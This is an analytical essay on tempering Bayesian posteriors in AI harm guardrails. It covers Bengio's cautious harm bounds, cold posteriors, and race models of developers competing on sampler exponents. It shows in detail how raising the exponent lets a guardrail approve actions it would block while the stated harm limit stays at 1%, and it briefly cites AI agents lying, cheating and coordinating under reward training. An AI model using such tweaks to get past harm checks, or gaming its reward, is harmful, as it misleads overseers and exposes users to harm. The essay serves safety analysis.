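Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts that an action will do no harm. Theory B has 10% and predicts a 50% chance of harm. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 1%.

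| β | Weight of theory B | Estimated chance of harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | Withholds |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | Withholds |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | Allows |
| 4 | 0.015% | 0.008% | Allows |

The decision changes at about β = 1.8. If the original probabilities were accurate, allowing 1,000 such actions would cause harm about 50 times, while a developer relying on the estimate at β = 2 would expect six.

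Sharpening can also make the guardrail too cautious. Suppose theory A has 60% of the posterior probability and predicts a 1.5% chance of harm, while theory B has 40% and predicts none. The estimated chance of harm is 0.9% at β = 1, so the guardrail allows the action. At β = 2 the estimate rises to 1.04%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

If the most probable theory has weight p, an exponent above 1 can multiply the harm estimate by at most 1/p, which is 1.7 in this case. Sharpening can therefore greatly exaggerate harm only if even the most probable theory has a small weight. There is no similar limit on how far sharpening can reduce the estimate, and in the first example the estimate falls towards zero.

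Wide spread can arise just from how the theories are written. Suppose theory A in the first example is really 100 different programs that make identical predictions, each with a weight of 0.9%. At β = 1 their weights add up to 90%, and the estimated harm is still 5%. At β = 2 their combined weight is less than theory B's, and the estimate rises to 28%. Splitting a theory into n equal versions multiplies its tempered weight by n^(1 − β), so β = 1 is the only exponent at which splitting never changes the estimate.

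### Cold posteriors

One reason to sharpen a posterior is that it has improved predictions in practice. A Bayesian neural network treats each possible setting of its parameters as a theory and averages the predictions of many settings. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found that sharpening the posterior made these averages more accurate. They called posteriors with a temperature T below 1 "cold".

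On CIFAR-10, a standard classification dataset of small images, results improved significantly at temperatures below 1/10 (exponents above 10). The advantage over T = 1 persisted down to T = 0.0001. At T = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best exponents were between about 5 and 100.

Raising a posterior to the tenth power is equivalent to counting every observation ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. Some earlier researchers did something similar by accident. In one project, a programming mistake set the temperature to 1 divided by the square root of the number of training examples, and in another, the researchers counted their data five times. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

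These results challenge the claim that β = 1 gives calibrated probabilities, because cold posteriors also reduced calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The claim holds only if the prior and the likelihood are correct. Wenzel and colleagues found that T = 1 performed best in a test with artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, so that both were correct.

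Later researchers have mostly looked for the error in those assumptions. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that common priors greatly overestimate how noisy the labels are in benchmarks such as CIFAR. Suppose a model with two possible labels assumes that one label in five is wrong, when the true figure is one in 65. Each label then counts as 4 to 1 evidence for a theory that predicted it, when the correct ratio is 64 to 1. Raising the likelihood to the third power corrects the mistake exactly. The paper also shows that for one kind of regression model, every temperature corresponds to an exact posterior under some other prior. No such direct equivalence exists for classification.

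*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputes the need for cold posteriors. It reports near-optimal performance without them and attributes the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same examples. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends tempering as a way to express the belief that the model is wrong. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) find that a wrong model produces the effect only when its posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the training data too loosely. Tuning the temperature then implicitly replaces the prior and likelihood with ones that are less wrong.

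### When flattening is the right correction

When none of the available theories is correct, the statistician Peter Grünwald advises flattening the posterior rather than sharpening it, by raising the likelihood to a power below 1.

A flatter posterior can be more accurate when the evidence is repeated. Suppose ten news reports each favour theory A over theory B by 2 to 1. A model that treats them as independent arrives at odds of 1,024 to 1. If all ten reports copied the same source, the correct odds are 2 to 1, and raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 gives those odds.

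The best exponent therefore depends on how the model is wrong. A developer who knew the error could correct the model. Otherwise, they could try several exponents and keep the one that best predicts held-out data, but this may not protect against rare harms. If theories A and B agree on every ordinary question and differ only about the dangerous action, all exponents get the same test score, even though the guardrail would withhold the action at β = 1 and allow it at β = 2.

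For a guardrail, sharpening and flattening also carry different risks. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio considers two errors a neural network can make when it approximates the posterior. If it gives weight to theories that the evidence doesn't support, it mainly becomes too cautious, because it still considers the correct theory. The serious danger is that it omits a plausible theory and becomes confidently wrong about harm. Such omissions are hard to detect because the network seldom samples a theory to which it gives almost no probability.

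Sharpening causes this second kind of error. A thousand draws from the original posterior would almost certainly include theory B, but a thousand draws at β = 4 would have only a 14% chance of including it. Errors from a mildly flattened posterior are more likely to be on the side of caution.

However, if there are infinitely many theories, flattening the prior can make its total weight infinite. Suppose the number of theories that take L bits to write grows as 2^(L/2), and each has a prior weight of 2^(−L). The theories of length L then have a combined weight of 2^(−L/2), and the sum over all lengths is finite. If β = 0.5 is applied to the prior as well as the likelihood, each length contributes a weight of 1, so the sum is infinite and no valid distribution exists before data arrive. Grünwald's method avoids this because it flattens only the likelihood.

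### A cautious bound on harm

Even at β = 1, several wrong theories can together outweigh the correct one in an average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If all of them are equally credible, the true probability of harm can be no higher than the most pessimistic member's prediction.

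Real theories are not equally credible, so the method looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. It selects the theory with the largest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and takes that theory's own prediction as the harm estimate. In the first example, the product is 0 for theory A and 0.05 for theory B. The method selects B and estimates a 50% chance of harm, ten times the Bayesian average.

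The paper proves that after enough independent observations, the true theory's probability of harm is no higher than this estimate. As data accumulate, the true theory eventually becomes more probable than any rival. If a rival still has the larger product after that, it must predict more harm than the true theory does, so its prediction is safe to use. The proof assumes that the true theory belongs to a countable set of theories and has a prior above zero. It does not establish how many observations are enough.

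The same proof works if all the posterior probabilities are first raised to the same positive power, because this leaves their order unchanged. The long-run guarantee therefore still holds after sharpening, but sharpening does have an effect before the evidence has settled which theory is right, which is when a guardrail is most useful. In the next table, theory A predicts a 0.1% chance of harm instead of none.

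| β | Bayesian average | Theory selected by the cautious method | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | B | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7% | B | 50% |
| 3 | 0.2% | A | 0.1% |

The Bayesian average falls below the 1% threshold at about β = 1.8. The cautious estimate drops sharply at about β = 2.8, where the odds of A against B, raised to the power β, exceed the 500-fold difference in predicted harm. If B is the true theory, the estimate at β = 3 is 500 times too low. As β approaches zero, the method approaches the prediction of the most pessimistic theory in the set and would block almost everything.

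This kind of confidence should come from evidence. With independent data, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival, on average, by the KL divergence between them. If the divergence is 0.1 nats, moving the odds from 9:1 to 81:1 takes about 22 observations. Setting β = 2 produces the same change with no new observations.

In his post, Bengio proposes a simpler rule that rejects an action if any single theory's posterior times its predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a 1% threshold, this rule blocks the first example's action at β = 1 and allows it at β = 2, just as averaging does. It can also miss a danger spread over many theories. If 20 theories have a weight of 1% each and all predict a 50% chance of harm, each product is 0.5%, so with the same threshold these theories don't block the action, although the average probability of harm is at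 least 10%.

The 2024 paper also covers data that are not independent. In general, its bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability makes them looser. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* reports that simulations agreed with the theory, but they used toy problems small enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

### The 2026 safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal into a list of requirements and a partly formal safety argument. Their Predictor is a network that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data separate facts from claims. For example, a web page that says the Earth is flat becomes a record that somebody said so, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. A scaffold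 of ordinary program code around the Predictor controls which predictions are released and uses the Predictor's harm estimates as a guardrail.

Three of the requirements are relevant to the exponent. First, the training objective must have the untempered Bayesian posterior as its only minimum. Second, training must not reward or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying it. This rule also applies to choosing among saved versions of the network. Third, every choice the scaffold makes must follow explicit, audited criteria.

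The paper does not discuss temperature or tempering, but the requirement on the objective rules out training towards any exponent other than 1. This matters for the proposal's claim that more computing power makes the system safer, because more computing power brings a network closer to whatever target it is trained towards. If that target were a sharpened posterior, more computing power would make the network reproduce the posterior's errors more accurately. The paper also notes that several programs can express the same causal model and that this can be hard to recognise. Under these conditions, a sharpened posterior depends on how the theories are written.

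The safety argument concerns Predictors that fall short of the exact posterior. It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. At any step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The paper argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. In its example, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. If one Predictor in a hundred made each necessary mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper includes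 this number only to give a sense of scale. It argues that C should stay small because nothing in training pushes the Predictor towards harmful outcomes.

A single exponent could produce this coordination. If theories A and B had their original 90% and 10% weights at each of the 10,000 turns, the guardrail would block every one at β = 1 and allow every one at β = 2. This inference from the tempering formula doesn't refute the theorem, because a sharpened target already violates the paper's requirements. But it means the argument from rarity gives no reassurance about a developer who ignores the requirement on the target.

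### Where the exponent acts

The 2026 guardrail measures how much releasing a prediction would raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, rather than comparing a harm estimate with a fixed percentage. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. With this guardrail, sharpening the theories and sharpening the final probabilities have opposite effects.

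The table shows how much releasing the answer increases the log-odds of harm in the version of the example where theory A predicts a 0.1% chance of harm. It assumes that both theories predict a 0.1% chance if the system withholds its answer.

| β | Exponent applied to the theories | Exponent applied to the final probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 15.9 |

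Sharpening the theories removes the warning from theory B, so the guardrail becomes more permissive. Sharpening the final probabilities multiplies all log-odds by β, so the guardrail becomes stricter. But with a fixed 1% threshold, sharpening the final probability with β = 2 would reduce a 5.1% estimate to 0.3% and allow the action. An auditor would therefore need to know the exponent's value, where it is applied, and which rule follows it.

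A developer who finds the guardrail too strict could also leave β alone and raise the threshold. A threshold of 6% would allow the original action at β = 1, and it would openly show how much risk the developer accepts. Using β = 2 instead would also allow the action, but the stated limit would remain 1% while the system accepted actions with a 5% chance of harm.

Strictness also has drawbacks. In the 2026 framework, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe option, and they say that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. An example would be a medical system that refuses to give advice in an emergency.

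### Choosing an exponent by user satisfaction

Suppose a company tries five exponents and keeps the one whose answers users rate highest. Users might prefer an exponent above 1, since it would often give firmer answers and fewer refusals. The 2026 paper does not discuss this practice, but its requirements imply that it would be a violation, at least during training. Training towards the chosen exponent would replace the required target, and choosing it by user ratings would select on the consequences of deployment.

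The case is less clear if the scaffold applies the exponent after training. Acceptable criteria for scaffold choices include calibration on the fixed training data and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. User satisfaction isn't listed, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a company could claim that an openly audited satisfaction score satisfies the wording. Using that score would still bring back the pressure to please evaluators, to which the paper attributes hidden goals in systems trained with human feedback. Using an exponent to correct measured calibration errors on fixed data fits the listed criteria better, though it could miss rare harms for the reason given earlier.

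A choice among five exponents carries at most 2.3 bits of information about what users want. That is far too little to give a Predictor a complicated hidden plan, but enough to switch off warnings from less probable theories.

### Objections and replies

One objection to this approach is that nobody can compute an exact posterior over so many theories. An approximation might act like a sharpened posterior even if no one chose an exponent. The approximation that takes the least compute keeps only the most probable theory, which is equivalent to an infinite β. Averaging over a small random sample can also leave out less probable theories. Five theories drawn from the original posterior would miss theory B 59% of the time, and the guardrail's harm estimate would then be zero.

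According to the 2026 paper, its accuracy claims apply in the limit of large data and computing power, and until then the system should use conservative margins and withhold answers when it is uncertain. Margins help if someone has measured the size of the error. Adding half a percentage point to every harm estimate would block the original action at β = 2, where the estimate is 0.6%, but not at β = 4, where it is 0.008%.

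Another objection is that the true theory may not be in the set. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online forum commentary on the 2024 bound, identifies the assumption that the set includes the true theory and the restriction to countable sets as the areas for further work. The 2024 paper notes that if the true theory is missing, the posterior can concentrate on the theories closest to it overall. Those theories can still be badly wrong about a rare harm, and no sharpening exponent can add the missing theory to the set.

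Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that the set of theories contains a correct one, because theories can be programs of any length. If they are right, Grünwald's reason for flattening doesn't apply to the ideal posterior. It could still apply to a trained network, which can represent only part of that set and may misjudge how strong its evidence is.

The forum commentary also argues that limiting the system's agency is a matter of governance, because no theorem about a training objective can stop someone from adding a scaffold that turns the Predictor into an agent. Such a theorem also cannot stop someone with access to the finished system from raising the exponent. The 2025 proposal likewise warns that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, and it says that technical measures must be combined with legislation, regulation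 and international treaties.

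## Two developers in competition: would each raise the exponent?

Anyone who controls a finished sampler can easily raise its exponent, and competition may give them a reason to. Suppose two developers, A and B, sell the sampler from the rare-exploit example, and each chooses an exponent β of 4 or 8. Raising β from 4 to 8 increases the share of good outputs from 63.9% to 94.3% and the share of exploits from 0.10% to 2.4%. Customers spend a fixed total of 100 a year, divided between the developers in proportion to their shares of good outputs.

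Exploits from either developer hurt both, perhaps because a scandal makes customers distrust the whole industry. Each developer loses L times the sum of the two exploit rates. If L is 100, each percentage point added to either rate lowers each developer's payoff by 1. The table shows yearly payoffs for L = 100, with A's listed first.

| | B at β = 4 | B at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A at β = 4 | 49.8 / 49.8 | 37.9 / 57.1 |
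| A at β = 8 | 57.1 / 37.9 | 45.2 / 45.2 |

If A moves to β = 8 while B stays at 4, A's income rises from 50 to 59.6, because 94.3/(94.3 + 63.9) is 59.6%. If B has already moved, following raises A's income from 40.4 back to 50, which is also a gain of 9.6. The move adds 2.31 percentage points of exploits, which cost A 0.0231 · L. Raising the exponent therefore leaves A better off whatever B does, as long as L is below about 415, and the same holds for B.

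The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Once both have raised the exponent, they split the market equally again, but the two increases together leave each developer worse off by 0.046 · L than if both had stayed at β = 4. At L = 100, that is a loss of 4.6 each.

If the developers can choose any exponent, competition for these customers still doesn't turn the samplers into maximizers. At L = 100, both developers settle at about β = 7, where 1.2% of outputs are exploits. Even with no penalty for exploits, they would stop near β = 8.2, where the share of good outputs peaks.

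That limit exists only because the customers can recognize a good output. Suppose they instead compare average scores on the proxy reward, for example on a public leaderboard. A developer who moves from β = 8 to β = 16 raises its average reward from 2.02 to 3.74 and takes 65% of the market, although 87% of its outputs are now exploits. The developer gains from this move if L is below about 18. If L is small enough, competition on the measured reward pushes both developers towards maximization.

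### Liability, growth and delay

The next table changes one assumption at a time and again allows only β = 4 and β = 8.

| Version | Raising β pays each developer if | Both developers would prefer that both stay at 4 if |
|---|---|---|
| Original | L is below 415 | L is above 0 |
| Each compensates the other for harm | L is below 207 | L is above 0 |
| The market grows with usefulness | L is below 1,027 | L is above 513 |
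| The harm arrives three years late | L is below 717 | L is above 0 |

If each developer is liable for the harm its exploits do to its rival, it bears 2L instead of L, which halves the threshold. At L = 100, both would still raise β. If exploits also do a total of 8L in harm to customers and bystanders, a developer liable for all the harm bears 10L and gains from raising β only if L is below about 41.

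In the growing market, each developer's income is proportional to its own rate of good outputs. Moving to β = 8 raises that income from 50 to 73.7 without reducing the rival's. If L is below 513, both developers now do better when both move to β = 8. If L is between 513 and 1,027, each still gains by raising β, but both lose if both do it.

Customers can also gain, which the assumption of a fixed market leaves out. If an exploit is worthless but harmless, the average true value of an output rises from 1.64 at β = 4 to 1.92 at β = 8. Customers lose from this increase in β only if the damage from each exploit exceeds the value of about 12 ordinary outputs. That may be true of a toxic drug or a security hole, but not of a slow schedule.

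In the last row, developers discount future losses by 20% a year, so harm three years away counts for 58% of its full size. Delay also weakens agreements. Suppose the developers agree to stay at β = 4, and both switch to β = 8 once a breach is discovered. At L = 100, the cheater gains 7.3 a year until discovery and then loses 4.6 a year. With a discount rate of 10%, cheating yields a net gain only if it stays hidden for more than about five years. At L = 20, staying hidden for one year is enough.

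### The race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar temptation, with n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

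If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is easy to derive. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

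Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everyone's. In the second case, the leading team keeps as much safety as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
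|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At μ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams that know each other's capability and μ = 2, halving e cuts it from 42% to 23%.

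The effect of extra competitors depends on who bears the harm. With five developers at β = 4, the first to raise β gains 6.9. If each developer still loses L per unit of exploits, raising β is worthwhile only when L is below 300, a lower threshold than with two developers. If the industry's total loss is instead the same as with two developers and is split among five, each developer bears a smaller share of the harm it causes, and the threshold rises to 750.

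Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified, and several of its simplifications matter for temperature. The model has one winner, and only the winner's safety counts, whereas two sampler companies can sell side by side and both cause harm. Each reduction in safety also gives a team the same advantage in the model, but raising the exponent stops adding good outputs near β = 8. A developer who understands this has a reason to stop there that the racing teams lack.

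### When rivals can hold back

Armstrong and colleagues leave out that companies competing for years can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

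Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept level with safety. If racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year, both firms earn more by keeping level. Racing can still be an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk, either racing or restraint is possible at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk.

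Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their progress, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Teams in their model choose once, so learning that a rival is close only makes cutting corners more tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate, so information lets each one punish a breach. This model better fits a sampler sold over many years, but it also suggests that restraint would be hard to sustain, because developers can hide an exponent by training it into the weights or building it into the reward.

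High risk to the company itself doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development, and unsafe development moves it ahead 1.5 times as fast. At the end, a company may lose everything it has earned, and the probability depends on how often it chose unsafe development.

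*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria for companies that always make the same choice. Two safe companies earn 59 each. An unsafe company facing a safe one earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, so it earns more on average than it would by being safe until the risk of losing everything reaches 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, it is stable for both companies to be safe or for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Companies that reach the unsafe equilibrium first could therefore stay there at risks where two safe companies would have stayed safe.

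### The contest and the shared harm

A developer in the sampler market can take customers from its rival by raising β, and it bears only part of the harm this causes. If a contract guaranteed each developer half the market, neither would gain anything by raising β, which would solve the problem completely. Making each developer pay for the harm it does to the other would only halve the threshold.

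*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two forces for companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between these two risks.

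These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75% is an outside group's judgement, and if it were 25%, the contest would close 69% of the gap. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the racing companies spend half their computing power on research. Discounting and the shared hazard explain only a small part of that assumed speed, so the contest has to explain the rest. The result shows how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether real companies face one that strong.

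Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. The same is true in the sampler market, because if A stays at β = 4 while B moves to 8, B's exploit rate rises and B also gains customers. The exploit rate weighted by sales is then 1.5%, compared with 2.4% if both move and 0.1% if neither does. A's restraint prevents about 40% of the increase that would occur if both moved, and A loses a fifth of its income by holding back.

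In Gan's model, companies that publish every advance immediately slow to the coordinated pace, because no company can get ahead. Publication would also remove much of the reason for developers to compete on a sampler's exponent. But if they published the weights too, anyone could sharpen the sampler, and the developers would lose control of the temperature.

### Pressures towards a lower exponent

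Competition can keep the exponent down if customers test for exploits. Suppose customers draw 100 outputs from each sampler and refuse to buy if they find one exploit. A sampler at β = 4 passes 90% of the time, and one at β = 8 passes only 9% of the time. If the market divides in proportion to the rate of good outputs times the chance of passing, a developer that moves to β = 8 while the other stays at β = 4 sees its share fall from 50% to 12%. Testing works for harms that a customer can recognize, such as toxicity, but not for an exploit that looks like a good output until years later.

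Some buyers, such as chemists filling a batch for laboratory tests, also want variety, and too much sharpening makes a sampler repetitive and sometimes unstable. Two developers might serve different customers, one selling varied candidates and the other single best answers. Someone who asks a language model for one solution has less reason to pay for variety, so the pressure to limit sharpening is probably weaker for language models.

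A regulator or an enforceable agreement could hold both developers at β = 4. At L = 100, each would then be 4.6 better off than if both had moved to 8. But a limit on β alone would be easy to evade, because squaring the reward has the same effect as doubling β.

A limit on the largest density ratio would close that loophole, because the ratio reflects how sharply the system samples, regardless of how the developer writes the reward. Inspectors would need access to the reward and the base distribution, and they could still underestimate the ratio if their samples contained no exploits.

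### Competition and restraint in 2026

Public debate about competition among AI companies has been about the speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Other industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

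These appeals are evidence that leading developers see a collective problem, since a company that wanted only to slow itself down would not need anyone else's agreement. They are weak evidence about temperature, because a company can release models more slowly while training each one harder against its reward, or release them quickly with a low exponent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, has a similar gap. According to Gan, it commits the companies to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. Audits could still affect the exponent indirectly if they measured exploit rates and customers or regulators acted on the results.

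In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published the same month, Bengio blames recent misconduct by AI agents on how companies train them. Reinforcement learning makes a system behave as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and larger models with longer training search more effectively for ways to get it. This fits the idealized result that training time acts as an exponent. Bengio says that the companies chose this path and that governance and a different training framework could correct it. His explanation concerns the effects of strong optimization, so it would apply even to a company with no competitors.

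Neither the race models nor these events track the exponent of a deployed reward-proportional sampler, so the case that competition raises exponents rests on analogy and on the incentives in examples like the one above. The closest evidence from real systems is that researchers removed the KL penalty from published training recipes, but the reason they gave was accuracy, not competition.

Public money is another way to weaken the contest. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing Scientist AI. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which will pay for researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office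 in Berlin. A Polish news report, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, puts Canada's share at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros (more than 160 million Canadian dollars), a total slightly above the announced maximum.

In the two-developer example, a grant that doesn't depend on market share would remove the gain of 9.6 from raising β. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit for a similar reason, to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Government funding may bring its own pressures. In LawZero's announcement, ministers from both countries mention technological sovereignty, and Canada's industry minister also mentions helping Canadian industries compete.

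The announcement includes no rule about temperature. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's leading models, and funding its developer doesn't stop the companies that run those models from competing for customers. A company that found the guardrail too strict could gain by sharpening the guardrail's posterior to β = 2, which was enough to let the harmful action through in the earlier example.
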